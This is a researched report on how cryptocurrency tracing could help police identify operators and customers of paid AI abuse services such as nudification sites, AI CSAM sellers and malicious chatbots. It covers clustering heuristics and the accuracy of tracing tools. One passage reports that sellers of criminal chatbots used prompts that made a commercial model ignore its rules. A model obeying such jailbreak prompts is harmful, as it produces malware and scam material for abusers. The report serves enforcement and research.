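# Can blockchain tracing support enforcement against anonymous paid AI abuse services?

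## What are paid AI abuse services, and how do customers pay them?

An AI abuse service is a business that sells AI output or AI tools made or marketed for unlawful or abusive use, such as fake nudes of real people or forged passports. Many of these services accept cryptocurrency from customers who give no name. Blockchain tracing means following cryptocurrency payments through the public ledgers that record them to work out who paid whom. Police have used it for more than a decade, first against online drug markets and later against sites that sold child sexual abuse material (CSAM, a term that covers both recorded and AI-generated images). In the last few years, they have also begun using it against AI abuse services.

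Tracing can support enforcement against these services, mainly by leading investigators from a service's payment address to a company that has somebody's passport details on file. A court can order that company to hand them over. A trace alone seldom produces a name, and it misses sales that are never recorded on a blockchain, which seem to make up a large part of this trade.

### The kinds of service

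Researchers know most about nudification sites, apps and bots, which use AI to turn uploaded photographs of real people into sexual images. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) examined 20 popular sites and found that 19 specialised in undressing women, while only half mentioned that the person in the photograph should have consented.

Other sellers offer AI-generated CSAM by subscription or make images to order. The platform targeted by Operation Cumberland, an international police action in 2025, charged users a nominal fee for a password. Forged-document generators such as OnlyFake produce pictures of passports and driving licences, which customers can submit to businesses that check identity remotely. Tracing depends on the same checks to identify people, so a good forgery can make a trace fail at its last step. Fraudsters also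 buy live face-swapping tools such as Haotian to pass for someone else on video calls.

Other services charge for chatbots, built on language models, that write malware, phishing emails and scam pages. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) examined several of these chatbots and found that most used models built by someone else. Some sellers used an open model that would answer anything, and others used prompts that got a commercial model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to ignore its rules.

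Besides the services themselves, some people build image models for harmful uses and post them publicly. *Monet* (2026) found 1,393 external links on the pages of 5,405 such models. Some led to PayPal or Alipay for donations, and others to paid memberships. Donations through PayPal and Alipay do not appear on a public blockchain.

### What a cryptocurrency payment leaves behind

A blockchain is a list of transactions, with identical copies kept on many computers. Bitcoin and Ethereum each have one, and anyone with an internet connection can read them. Each transaction moves an amount from one address to another at a recorded time. An address is a string of letters and digits that can receive coins, with no name attached. A wallet is the app or device that keeps the secret keys to a person's addresses, and a person can have as many addresses as they like.

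A customer who wants to pay a nudification service $10 in bitcoin might first open an account at an exchange, a business that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money or other coins. In most large economies, "know your customer" (KYC) rules require the exchange to verify his identity, usually with a passport or driving licence. He then buys the bitcoin with his bank card and sends it to the address on the service's checkout page.

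Anyone can now look up that address and see that $10 worth of bitcoin arrived, when, and from which other address, but not the customer's name. The exchange knows which account holder requested the payment, and police who recognise the sending address as the exchange's can ask it for his name with a legal order. They can identify the operator, the person who runs the service and receives its income, in the same way when he sells his takings through an exchange to spend the money.

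Bitcoin's price fluctuates, so some sellers prefer a stablecoin, a coin pegged to a currency such as the dollar. Stablecoin payments also appear on public blockchains. For police, the important difference is that a company issues the coin and can often freeze what a given address holds. Payments are harder to trace when customers use mixers, which pool many users' coins to hide which payment came from whom, or privacy coins, whose design hides the sender, recipient or amount.

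### What nudification services charge and earn

The widest survey of the market is *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation based in London. ISD analysts searched Google, Bing and Yahoo, followed links from the results and from social media posts, and checked each candidate by hand. They found 181 sites in March 2026. Together the sites drew over 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the busiest drew 9 million.

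Those are modelled estimates from SimilarWeb, a web analytics company, which had no data for 21 of the sites. Someone who visits three of the sites is presumably counted three times. For comparison, ISD cites a 2023 count by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, of 24 million visitors to 34 providers in one month.

Indicator (2025), a publication that investigates digital deception, reports much less traffic than ISD. It put ten leading sites at just over 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months, whereas ISD's top ten had 161 million visits in the three months from December, or more than 50 million a month. The most likely reason is that ISD included face-swapping sites and general image editors that lacked safeguards. Much of ISD's traffic may therefore come from people with no interest in nudification, so multiplying 40 million visitors by a price would not give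 a reliable market size.

Prices are low. Gibson and colleagues found a mean of $0.31 per image on the cheapest paid plan in July 2024, with a range from $0.06 to $1.00. Two years later, ISD found prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per image, though customers mostly buy packs of credits for $9.99 to $49.99 or subscriptions for $9.99 to $19.99 a month. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* (Patane, 2026), Graphika's account of the trade between August 2025 and March 2026, describes the same arrangement, with credits under names like "gems" and "desires".

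Services have an ordinary commercial reason to sell in packs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two technologies meet, points out that payments of a few cents failed to catch on even after cryptocurrency removed the need for a traditional financial intermediary, because people dislike repeatedly deciding whether such small purchases are worth it. Packs also help investigators a little. If a service sells only at four or five listed prices, incoming payments at exactly those prices are probably sales.

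Estimates of income are much less reliable than estimates of price. Santiago Lakatos, lead author of Indicator's 2025 review of 85 nudification sites, produced what he and his co-author believe is the first estimate of the sites' turnover. *AI-powered 'nudify' apps fuel deadly wave of digital blackmail* (AFP, 2025) reports that the analysis put turnover at $2.6 million to $18.4 million for 18 of the sites over the six months to May 2025, and at up to $36 million a year for all 85. The range for the 18 sites spans a factor of seven, and doubling its top to cover a year gives $36.8 million, almost exactly the estimate for all 85. The annual figure is therefore a ceiling and gives very little indication of the likely amount.

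Apps may earn more than websites. ISD cites a January 2026 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, which found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could undress women in photographs. Users had downloaded the apps 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million, including any revenue from other uses. The two stores later deleted most of them.

### How the money comes in

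Gibson and colleagues opened their 20 sites from the United States in a clean browser and recorded every payment option. Two researchers coded the first ten sites separately and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Seventeen of the 20 sites accepted cryptocurrency. Five of those accepted nothing else, and four gave a 10% to 20% discount for paying with it. Eight sites accepted PayPal and seven accepted cards.

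ISD's automated scan seems to contradict this. It found references to cryptocurrency on only 24 of 181 sites, compared with 39 for Square, 25 for Stripe and 20 for PayPal, and ISD concluded that conventional card processing was the most common payment method.

The hand count deserves more trust. The scanner checks only what a page displays and does not click through to the checkout, 27 of the 181 sites did not respond properly to it, and ISD thinks its cryptocurrency figure is too low. The card figures are probably too high. ISD did not confirm that there was a working merchant account behind any of the companies' logos, and stresses that it has no evidence the companies knew the sites were using their names. Some matches for "Square" may also refer to the shape, since these sites make images.

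ISD analysts followed the payment pages of 28 of the busier sites through to the processor and often found a cryptocurrency intermediary behind the card logos. The customer enters a card number at a familiar Visa checkout, but the service receives cryptocurrency. A bank that would refuse to process payments for a nudification service may therefore never learn that one is involved. Lakatos also found that some of his 85 sites took card payments using Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo and Telegram, either directly or through another intermediary.

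At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, the in-app currency of the messaging service Telegram. Most of the nudification bots on Telegram, of which ISD counted at least 36, also accept Stars. Customers can buy Stars through Apple's or Google's app store. Both companies ban apps that make non-consensual nudes, but they process purchases of Stars that customers can then spend on such images.

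One site with more than a million visitors a month accepted 12 cryptocurrencies, including stablecoins. It also recruited people to receive customers' money through their personal payment apps and pass it on. These recruits leave records in their own names, so the arrangement seems fairly risky for everyone involved except the operator.

These businesses also pay affiliates a share of the sales they bring in. Eight of the 20 sites in the Gibson study did this, at rates of 25% to 50% where disclosed, and at least three paid in cryptocurrency. ISD describes one service that pays up to 40%, weekly, in the stablecoin USDT, and claims to have paid out $2.6 million. If that were true, affiliates would have brought in at least $6.5 million of sales. Patane reports what looks like the same claim and could not verify it, and a service recruiting affiliates has an incentive to exaggerate. Still, each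 USDT payout is a public transaction, so an investigator could in principle test the claim, and an affiliate who cashes out at an exchange has passed an identity check.

### A revenue trace from 2023

The study by Lin and colleagues is the only one in this literature that resembles an actual trace. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 25 that advertised criminal language models. The listings led to 14 services. Eight charged about $65 to $199 a month, and three had storefronts on platforms that handle cryptocurrency payments.

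The researchers found that two of the cryptocurrency addresses they had gathered, one on Bitcoin and one on Ethereum, belonged to WormGPT, the best known of the services. Using public websites that display blockchain records, they found 27 payments to the Bitcoin address and 57 to the Ethereum address between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They checked the amounts against the advertised prices and calculated a total of $28,325.

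This figure has been influential, but the dollar values behind it don't match the coin amounts. The paper reports takings of 0.241 bitcoin, valued at $26,783, and 2.41 ether, valued at $1,542. Bitcoin traded between roughly $25,000 and $30,000 in those weeks, so 0.241 bitcoin was worth six or seven thousand dollars. The 2.41 ether was worth around $4,000, more than the paper's value. Recalculated from the coin amounts, WormGPT's takings were roughly $10,000 to $12,000, unless the paper got those amounts wrong.

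The researchers paid WormGPT and two other services, and none of the three gave them access. Buyers on underground forums also complained that they had paid for WormGPT and never received access. Some of the 84 payments may therefore have come from people who were scammed and never used a criminal chatbot, and blockchain data can't distinguish these payments from those of actual users.

The researchers stopped after adding up the payments, because identifying sellers was against the ethics guidelines they had agreed with their university's review board. The study therefore shows how easily an outsider can total a service's income from a known address, but leaves open whether anyone could have found the person who collected it.

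### Paid and free AI-generated CSAM

The main figures on CSAM come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and has it taken down. Its page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* lists 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. Analysts identified 8,029 criminal images and videos in the 2025 reports. These totals cover AI-generated material whether or not the person who posted it wanted money.

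The IWF's *Analysis of Commercial Sites* covers commercial material separately, but does not distinguish AI-generated images from recorded abuse. Of 311,610 webpages with confirmed CSAM in 2025, 15,031 (5%) were commercial, up from 7,028 the year before. Most of these made money indirectly, for example through links to other sites, and 1,550 offered a direct purchase. Where analysts could see the payment options, 1,002 pages offered cryptocurrency, 901 a money transfer service and 148 a credit card, with some pages offering several. *'On-demand premium access' to children's suffering as gangs reap profits* (2026), the IWF's announcement of the increase, calls the 15,031 "sites", but they are webpages, and one seller can have many.

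The IWF has documented commercial AI-generated CSAM but has not given a figure for how much exists. The summary of its annual report for 2025 refers to "early signs of commercialisation", meaning subscription services that make content to order.

Its longer study of AI-generated material, *Harm without limits* (2026), suggests that free sharing is the norm on dark web forums. The most skilled makers there receive thanks and build a reputation, but do not sell their work, "at least openly". Hugh Nelson, whom a British court convicted in 2024, turned ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, sold some and gave others away.

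The IWF's analysts cannot get past paywalls or into encrypted spaces (Euronews, *Infinite violations*, 2026), so their count leaves out anything that sellers show only to paying customers. The true commercial share could therefore be much larger than the forums suggest. When people give material away, there is no payment to trace, so police have to find those offenders by other means.

### What the ledger leaves out

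The customer with $10 to spend might pay by card through an intermediary, which charges his card and sends cryptocurrency to the service. The blockchain shows only a payment from the intermediary, alongside those it makes for other customers and merchants. The customer's name, card number and billing address are in the intermediary's files. Even a perfect trace would therefore lead the police only to the intermediary. Identifying the customer would then depend on whether the intermediary kept proper records and whether a court with authority over it would order it to produce them.

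Several of the payment processors ISD examined also create a new address for each sale, so an investigator who makes a test purchase finds an address containing only that payment. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, could see all of WormGPT's income. ISD's scan found wallet addresses in plain view on only 20 of its 181 sites.

Customers can buy through an app store without using a blockchain. The Tech Transparency Project reported $117 million in such sales. If that is roughly right, it is over three times Indicator's highest annual figure for 85 websites, and Apple and Google hold the sales records. How the websites' own sales divide between cards and cryptocurrency is unknown. Neither ISD nor Gibson and colleagues bought anything, in ISD's case for ethical reasons, and the payment options on a checkout page are little evidence of which ones customers use.

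The company that collects the money may not be the one that provides the service. ISD found that one of the busiest sites was registered in both England and Belize and had terms of service under Estonian law. One entity collected payments while another ran the tool. None of the 14 companies ISD could identify in its sample was registered in a single jurisdiction with transparent ownership. A legal order that binds one of these companies may therefore obtain nothing from a related company.

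Businesses other than payment firms also hold records. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the technologies behind AI-made intimate images, lists payment processors alongside hosting companies, domain name services and sign-in providers. Lakatos found that 53 of the 85 sites he studied let customers log in with a Google account. If a customer did so and then paid by card, the sign-in record may be more useful to the police than anything on a blockchain.

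## How does tracing turn a payment into a name?

When a customer pays on a public blockchain, an investigator can start from a single address that the service uses. *Safeguarding the evidential value of forensic cryptocurrency investigations* (Fröwis, Gottschalk et al., 2020) describes the usual process. The investigator follows the money from a suspect address to an exit point, typically an exchange, and along the way groups the address with others that the same party controls and puts a name to the group. The investigator then asks the exchange who owns the account that received the coins.

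### Finding an address

Investigators need a payment address to begin tracing. Some services print one on their payment page. Others show one only to buyers, so the investigator has to place an order. Police may also find addresses on a seized server or a customer's phone. *Decoding Crypto Crime*, a police handbook from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, mentions investigators who had to go back to victims because nobody had written the address down.

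In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues labelled bitcoin addresses by making 344 transactions with exchanges, gambling sites, shops and other bitcoin businesses. They knew which address was their own in each transaction, so the other had to belong to the business or to whoever handled its payments. This gave them 1,070 labelled addresses. On Silk Road, the best-known online drug market of the time, they opened an account and moved money without buying any drugs. An investigator could probably label the addresses of a nudification service that sells credits in a similar way, by buying a pack without uploading a photograph.

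### Grouping addresses that spend together

A test purchase usually reveals one address, but a service may have thousands. Analysts group addresses that they judge to be under one party's control into clusters, mostly using the co-spend heuristic.

A Bitcoin address holds each payment it receives as a separate amount. When a wallet needs more than any one of these amounts, it combines several, possibly from different addresses, as the inputs of a single transaction. The sender must sign for each input with the secret key of the address that holds it. Whoever made the transaction therefore presumably had all the keys, so the heuristic assigns all the sending addresses to one owner.

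The heuristic can also link addresses that never appear in the same transaction. If address A spends with B in one transaction, and B spends with C in another, it assigns all three to the same owner. When Meiklejohn and colleagues applied this to the whole Bitcoin blockchain in April 2013, it grouped about 12 million addresses into 5.6 million clusters.

Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, anticipated this and advised people to use a new key pair for each transaction. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, Harrigan and Fretter (2016) asked why clustering still worked seven years later. (Fretter worked for Elliptic, a company that sells tracing, though the analysis uses the public blockchain.) Much of the reason is that people ignored the advice, reusing addresses and merging clusters when they had no need to.

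Large services were particularly easy to see. Excluding one anomalous cluster, Harrigan and Fretter found 1,955 clusters with at least 1,000 addresses each, which together held 16% of all addresses and accounted for 23% of all transaction outputs (the amounts that transactions pay out). Anyone who can name the owners of those clusters can name at least one party to a large share of Bitcoin payments.

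They also found that clusters usually grow by one new address at a time, and that two large clusters rarely merge. This helps an investigator whose test purchase went to a new address. When the operator combines the payments he has received, that address will probably join an older cluster, which somebody may already have named.

The heuristic fails when one transaction contains inputs from different people. Some users arrange this on purpose with CoinJoin, which lets several people build one joint transaction that hides who paid whom. It can also happen by accident, as it did at Mt. Gox, once a leading bitcoin exchange. Mt. Gox let customers import the secret keys from their own wallets, then spent coins together from addresses that had belonged to many people. The heuristic merged those addresses into a cluster of more than ten million. That was the anomaly Harrigan and Fretter left out.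 They suggest treating any sudden merger of two large clusters as a warning sign.

A cluster can also be too small. The heuristic can't link an address to others if it has never spent alongside another address. Meiklejohn and colleagues found 20 separate clusters that all belonged to the exchange Mt. Gox, and Harrigan and Fretter note that no single cluster captured all the dealings that Coinbase, another exchange, had with its customers.

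A cluster shows who controls the keys, which isn't always who earns the money. Many of the shops in the 2013 study took bitcoin through BitPay, a payment processor, so buying from them mostly revealed BitPay's addresses. Many nudification sites also use processors. If a processor spends its merchants' receipts together, the heuristic will put a nudification service's sales in the same cluster as its other merchants' sales.

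### Following the change

Bitcoin transactions spend each input whole, as a shopper hands over a whole banknote. A customer who has 0.01 bitcoin at one address and owes 0.006 must spend the full 0.01. His wallet sends 0.006 to the seller and returns the rest, less a fee, as change to an address of his own, often a new one. The ledger records both outputs but doesn't mark which is the change.

A change heuristic is a rule for guessing which output of a transaction returns change to the sender. The analyst can then add that output's address to the sender's cluster and keep following the sender's money. The 2013 rule treated an address as change if it was the only one in the transaction that had never appeared on the blockchain before. Wallets of the time created a fresh address for change, while a recipient's address was more likely to have been used before. If several addresses were new, the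 rule did not identify the change.

The change-address rule is weaker than the co-spend heuristic because it depends on the habits of wallet software. If a customer's wallet sends change to an address it has used before, and the shop has just created a new address for the sale, the rule mistakes the shop's address for the change address and merges the customer with the shop. Because links chain together, a few such mistakes can join very large clusters. Even after Meiklejohn and colleagues had made their rule much more cautious, it produced a cluster of 1.6 million addresses that included Mt. Gox, Silk Road and BitPay. They then excluded the transaction patterns responsible and removed some remaining errors by hand.

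For years nobody could test such rules properly, because nobody outside the tracing companies had a large set of transactions in which the change output was known. Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, built one from the blockchain itself. People often spend their change later, together with coins from one of the addresses they originally paid from, and the co-spend heuristic then reveals which output was the change. The researchers used 35.26 million such transactions to test 26 change heuristics.

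Some of the heuristics used the transaction itself. Prices tend to be round numbers, so the output with more trailing zeros is more likely to be the payment. Others compared technical settings between successive transactions, because the same wallet software will probably create the sender's next transaction too. Most heuristics were rarely wrong but identified an output in only a minority of transactions, and their usefulness varied as wallets changed. A machine learning model that combined them found about twice as many change outputs as a simple vote among the heuristics, at the same low false positive rate.

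The test can only include people who later revealed which addresses they controlled by spending from them together. Operators who are careful to avoid this are less likely to be in the sample, so the results may overstate how well the heuristics work in criminal cases.

Runaway merging happened even with a good model. Möser and Narayanan accepted only predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 99%, and still got a cluster of 224 million addresses that contained 113 of 273 labelled services. They fixed most of this by keeping two clusters separate whenever the model gave a high probability that one had paid the other. Only seven cases then remained in which two labelled services had merged. When they applied the 2013 rule to the same data without manual correction, it merged 177 labelled clusters into one.

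The choice of clustering method also affects estimates of how much money moved. With the improved clusters, the estimated amount that 15 darknet markets had sent to exchanges rose by 13.8%, from 823,839 BTC to 937,330 BTC.

Analysts still start from these heuristics. In *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis (2026) use them to build clusters, then train a neural network to flag suspicious-looking merges, because a single transaction can wrongly join two unrelated users.

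### Attaching a label

A cluster is anonymous until somebody attaches a name to one of its addresses, a step known as attribution. The label then applies to every address in the cluster. With the 344 transactions of 2013, researchers labelled 1,070 addresses by hand, which let them name more than 1.8 million.

Mistakes spread in the same way. Fröwis and colleagues warn that a false label, whether accidental or planted, could bring suspicion on innocent people. Labels can also be vague, because an address labeled "ransomware" might belong to the attacker or to a victim who paid. The paper recommends that investigators record where each label came from and what anyone has done to it since. This is easier for a label from an officer's own test purchase than for one from a forum post. For a label from a tracing company's database, it depends on whether the company will explain the label.

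Some addresses should have two labels. An exchange usually creates a deposit address for each customer and keeps the secret key, so the exchange controls the address but the customer decides when the money moves. *Watch Your Back* (2022), a study of the finances of 30 malware families, calls this double ownership. It found 23 exchange deposit addresses that malware used to collect stolen coins, which means the thieves had the money paid straight into their exchange accounts.

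### Following the coins to an exchange

Most operators want to spend their income, and for large sums this has usually meant using an exchange. Meiklejohn and colleagues traced 3,171 BTC stolen in 2012 from Betcoin, a gambling site. The thief left the coins untouched for almost a year, then gathered them into one address and began paying out small amounts, sending the remainder to a new change address each time. This pattern is called a peeling chain. The researchers followed the change and saw a payment to an exchange called Bitcoin-24 after ten steps, and one to Mt. Gox after ten more. In total, they traced 374 BTC to known exchanges. One deposit is enough to ask an exchange about, so they didn't need to account for the other 2,800 BTC.

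In *How to Peel a Million*, Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues (2022) presented a safer way to follow this kind of chain, continuing only while each transaction has the same technical features as the cluster where the chain started. They tested the method on clusters supplied by Chainalysis, a company that sells tracing.

The trace has to stop at the exchange. An exchange pools its customers' deposits, so the coins that leave it next probably belong to somebody else. An analyst who fails to recognise an exchange will include thousands of unrelated people in the trace, and may conclude that two criminals know each other when they only use the same exchange. Commercial labels don't cover every exchange address, so *Watch Your Back* trains a classifier to recognise unlabelled exchanges.

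### Three payments

Suppose Adam, Ben and Carl each buy credits from a nudification service, which shows each of them a different address. Carl is a police officer making a test purchase. A few days later somebody moves the takings. The ledger now contains four transactions, with letters here in place of the long strings of characters:

| Transaction | Inputs | Outputs | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 BTC from E | 0.004 BTC to A; 0.1959 BTC to thirty other addresses | 0.0001 BTC |
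| 2 | 0.01 BTC from K | 0.006 BTC to B; 0.0039 BTC to L | 0.0001 BTC |
| 3 | 0.0051 BTC from P | 0.005 BTC to C | 0.0001 BTC |
| 4 | 0.004 BTC from A; 0.006 BTC from B; 0.005 BTC from C | 0.0149 BTC to D | 0.0001 BTC |

The ledger records these amounts, the addresses and the times, but nothing about people. Carl paid C and received his credits, so he knows that C takes money for the service.

Carl then looks forward and sees that transaction 4 spends A, B and C together. He infers that one party has the keys to all three, and so that A and B belong to the service too. Next he needs to know what D is. D is the only output of transaction 4, so there is no change to follow, and Möser and Narayanan point out that such transactions give no reliable sign of whether the sender and the recipient are the same person. But if D's coins later move in a single transaction with many other deposits, and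 this places D in a cluster that a tracing company has labelled as an exchange, Carl can infer that D is a deposit address. The exchange's records would then show which customer it was for.

Only the exchange can supply the rest. It should have the customer's name and identity documents. According to OSCE's *Following the Money 2.0* (2026), it should also have records of the customer's other transactions and log-ins, which may help show who was really using the account.

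The named customer may not be the operator. *Detection of Crowdsourcing Cryptocurrency Laundering via Multi-Task Collaboration* (2025) describes networks that recruit ordinary people to pass an exchange's identity check and launder other people's stablecoins. At least one large nudification site already recruits people to collect its customers' payments. If the named customer is a recruit, the exchange's records lead Carl to someone he can question, but that person may not know who runs the service.

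Carl can also check which other addresses have paid into D. Some may belong to the same service even though they have never spent alongside A, B or C, which is why *Watch Your Back* traces in both directions. But anybody can send coins to any address, so a payment into D could also have come from someone with no connection to the service.

Adam is the easier customer to identify by tracing backward. Transaction 1 pays 31 addresses at once, and exchanges often combine withdrawals this way. If Carl has a label that links E to an exchange, he can ask the exchange who requested the withdrawal of 0.004 BTC to A. The exchange's records should lead to Adam's account.

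Ben paid from his own wallet. Carl already thinks that B belongs to the service, so he can infer that L is Ben's change without any heuristic. The 2013 rule would not identify the change for an analyst who knew nothing about B and saw that B and L were both new. If the 0.01 BTC at K came from an exchange the week before, that exchange can name the person who withdrew it. But the ledger looks the same whether Ben withdrew the coins to his own wallet or somebody else withdrew them to pay Ben. Every extra step between the exchange and the service adds similar doubt. The change may help settle it, because if Ben later sends the 0.0039 BTC at L to an exchange where he has an account, Carl will have a second record to compare with the first.

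All of this assumes that the service itself controls A, B and C. If a payment processor controls them, Adam and Ben may have bought something legal from another merchant. Carl could check whether 0.004 and 0.006 BTC match the service's listed prices on those days, but he would still need the processor's records. For reasons like this, investigators mostly treat clusters as leads and look for supporting evidence, as *Improved Bitcoin simulation model and address heuristic method* (2025) notes.

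### Stablecoins on Ethereum and Tron

Many customers pay in stablecoins such as USDT, which mostly move on Ethereum and Tron. These blockchains keep a balance for each address, much as a bank does for each account, and an ordinary transfer moves an amount from one address to another. There are no separate inputs to combine and no change to return, so the two main Bitcoin heuristics don't apply. *Reuse of Public Keys Across UTXO and Account-Based Cryptocurrencies* (Stütz, Stifter et al., 2026) confirms that this design has no direct equivalent of co-spending.

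*Cryptocurrency Address Clustering and Labeling* (2020) reports that investigators need clustering less on Ethereum, because people tend to keep the same address. One address can therefore show most of what a service has earned, as WormGPT's Ethereum address did. The paper also notes that the vast majority of Ethereum accounts have no label.

If the service does give each customer a new address, the link between those addresses may appear one step later than it would on Bitcoin. Suppose Adam, Ben and Carl had paid in USDT. The operator would need three separate transfers to move the money to an exchange, and no single transfer would link A, B and C. But if all three went to D, the operator's deposit address, an analyst could infer that A, B and C have one owner.

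*Tutela* (2022), an open-source tool for Ethereum, automates this inference. Exchanges don't publish their deposit addresses, so the tool first looks for addresses that receive a payment and soon forward nearly the same amount to an exchange's main address, with limits on the delay and the difference in amount. It then groups the addresses that have paid into the same deposit address.

*Tutela* seems too optimistic in claiming that any uncertainty must come from mistakes in spotting the deposit addresses. The malware operators in *Watch Your Back* had victims send money straight to deposit addresses at exchanges, and an abuse service could have its customers do the same. The heuristic would then treat all the customers as one person, and group them with the operator if the operator had ever paid into the same address.

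Stütz and colleagues mention two other Ethereum methods. One is based on people collecting the same token giveaway with several addresses, and the other on owners authorising one of their addresses to spend another's tokens. Both seem less likely to help with a service that only receives payments.

The researchers' own method is stronger but applies less often. Bitcoin, Ethereum and Tron can all use the same kind of secret key, and some people use one key on more than one blockchain. Spending coins reveals the matching public key, so an analyst can compare public keys across blockchains. If the same key has signed transactions on two of them, the same party almost certainly controls both addresses, and a Bitcoin cluster can then help to group Ethereum addresses. The researchers found 497,178 public keys in use on both Bitcoin and Ethereum, about one in 450 of the Ethereum keys they collected,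 so an investigator is unlikely to find an operator's key among them.

Tron is harder to study. *Decoding TRON* (2025) cautions that methods for detecting crime and identifying users on Bitcoin and Ethereum may not work there because the data differ. On both Ethereum and Tron, money can also pass through smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move coins automatically. *A Survey of Transaction Tracing Techniques for Blockchain Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2025) explains that coins can cross from one blockchain to another this way. The analyst then has to match a deposit on one blockchain with a withdrawal on another.

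A stablecoin's issuer can seldom name the person behind a payment, according to a 2026 guide that the OSCE drafted with the compliance team of Tether, the issuer of USDT. Tether checks the identity of customers who buy USDT from it directly or redeem it for dollars. Everyone else gets USDT from an exchange or another holder, and Tether has no identity documents for them. It can still freeze coins before anyone has identified the holder.

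## How accurate is tracing, and have courts accepted it?

A tracing tool can miss an address that belongs to a service, or wrongly attribute someone else's address to it. In the best independent test so far, a leading tool often missed addresses but rarely attributed one wrongly. A US federal judge has let a jury hear evidence from the same tool, but he ruled more than a year before researchers published that test.

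### Checking a tool against seized records

Outsiders can seldom check a tracing company's labels, because only the operator knows which addresses a service controlled. A police seizure makes a check possible if the service's records list its addresses. In *Ghost Clusters*, Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) compared the labels of Chainalysis, which they describe as the market leader, with data from three seized services: the darknet markets Hansa Market and Wall Street Market, and the mixer BestMixer.

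The researchers first interviewed front-line investigators about how they trace cryptocurrency with commercial tools, so that the test would resemble real police work. They then made three comparisons. Address overlap is how many of a service's real addresses carry its label, and money flows are how much of the money moving through the service is visible with the tool. Address roles are what each address did, which is relevant because an address that collects payments from thousands of customers matters more to an investigator than one that received a single payment.

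For the three services, Chainalysis's attribution was between 24.54% and 94.85% accurate, with fewer than 0.5% false positives (addresses wrongly attributed to a service). The researchers call this a reliable lower bound. If the tool labels an address as Hansa's, the label is almost certainly right, but the tool may have found only a quarter of the service's addresses. An investigator tracing a live service has no seized records to check against, so can't tell which end of the range applies.

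Some of the variation arises because a tool must identify a few key addresses to reach high coverage (the share of a service's real addresses that the tool has attributed to it). Coverage also changed over time, so an exchange that checked a customer's payment in March and found nothing might get a warning about the same payment in September.

Chainalysis's own crime totals show how large these changes can be. The company first estimated that illicit addresses received $24.2 billion in 2023. A year later, *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the estimate to $46.1 billion. Much of the increase came from organisations that provide laundering services, such as the vendors on Huione. A company that sells tracing has some interest in reporting large crime totals, but this revision also shows how much its earlier labels had missed.

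Lubbertsen and colleagues also included a second tracing company and found that the results were hard to generalise, so a police force that uses a rival product can't assume that Chainalysis's low error rate applies to that product.

The researchers did not test any AI abuse services. Darknet markets and mixers attract a lot of police attention, so tracing companies have good reason to label them carefully. Coverage of a small nudification site is probably near the bottom of the range or below it, especially if a payment processor creates a new address for each sale.

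### What the errors do to a case

Suppose a nudification service sold one $20 pack to each of 10,000 customers and gave each customer a different payment address. If a tracing tool covers 24.54% of those addresses, police will miss 7,546 sales worth $150,920. If it covers 94.85%, they will miss 515 sales worth $10,300.

False positives affect people who had nothing to do with the service. If a tool labels 10,000 addresses as the service's and 0.5% of the labels are wrong, 50 of the addresses belong to somebody else. If one of those belongs to an online shop, everybody who paid the shop would look like a customer of the service.

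Tracing can therefore put many more people wrongly under suspicion than there are wrong addresses. Suppose each of the 9,950 correct addresses received money from one person, and each of the 50 wrong ones received money from 20 people. Using the tool would put 10,950 people under suspicion, and 1,000 of them (9%) would never have paid the service.

The researchers measured the 0.5% figure on the addresses of three services, before anyone had asked an exchange for a name, so it isn't the chance that a named person is innocent. Even when the cluster is perfectly accurate, the account holder the exchange names may not be the person who paid.

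Kappos and colleagues tested their method of following peeling chains on a smaller set of 120 Chainalysis clusters, 60 of which Chainalysis had judged true and 60 false. An even split is a sensible way to test whether a method can tell true clusters from false ones, but it can't show how common false clusters are in ordinary use, where presumably far fewer than half are false. Any mistakes Chainalysis made in sorting the clusters would have carried over into the test.

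### Estimating what a service earned

Police and prosecutors also use traces to estimate criminals' income, and the method can affect the estimate more than the data does. In *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations*, Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero (2023) reviewed 12 earlier studies of criminals' bitcoin revenue and wrote a program that could apply the different methods to the same starting addresses, up to the same date.

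Gomez and colleagues began with CryptoLocker, a type of ransomware (malware that locks victims' files until they pay). Estimates of its revenue in five earlier studies ranged from $310,472 to $1.1 million. The researchers started with two addresses known to belong to CryptoLocker, which had received $12,532 in direct payments. Using the co-spend heuristic, they found 966 more addresses, which raised the total to $528,046. When they counted only payments that matched the ransom amounts and the dates of the attacks, the total fell to $309,935.

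Next they added two addresses from one of the earlier studies, and the co-spend total jumped to $26.4 billion across 12.8 million addresses. At least one of the new addresses evidently belonged to the cluster of an exchange or similar business, so the heuristic counted deposits by that business's other customers as ransom.

The researchers then counted only direct payments to any address of that kind, filtered them by amount and date, and removed duplicates. The total came to $305,080. The same steps starting from the original two addresses gave $304,791, so the filters affected the total far more than the choice of starting addresses.

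These results show that such estimates, which researchers had generally assumed to err on the low side, can also be far too high. The change heuristics did particularly badly, putting CryptoLocker in a cluster of 160 million addresses, and the researchers gave up on the calculation after five days. According to Gomez and colleagues, Kappos's team had also found that most change heuristics produce many false positives.

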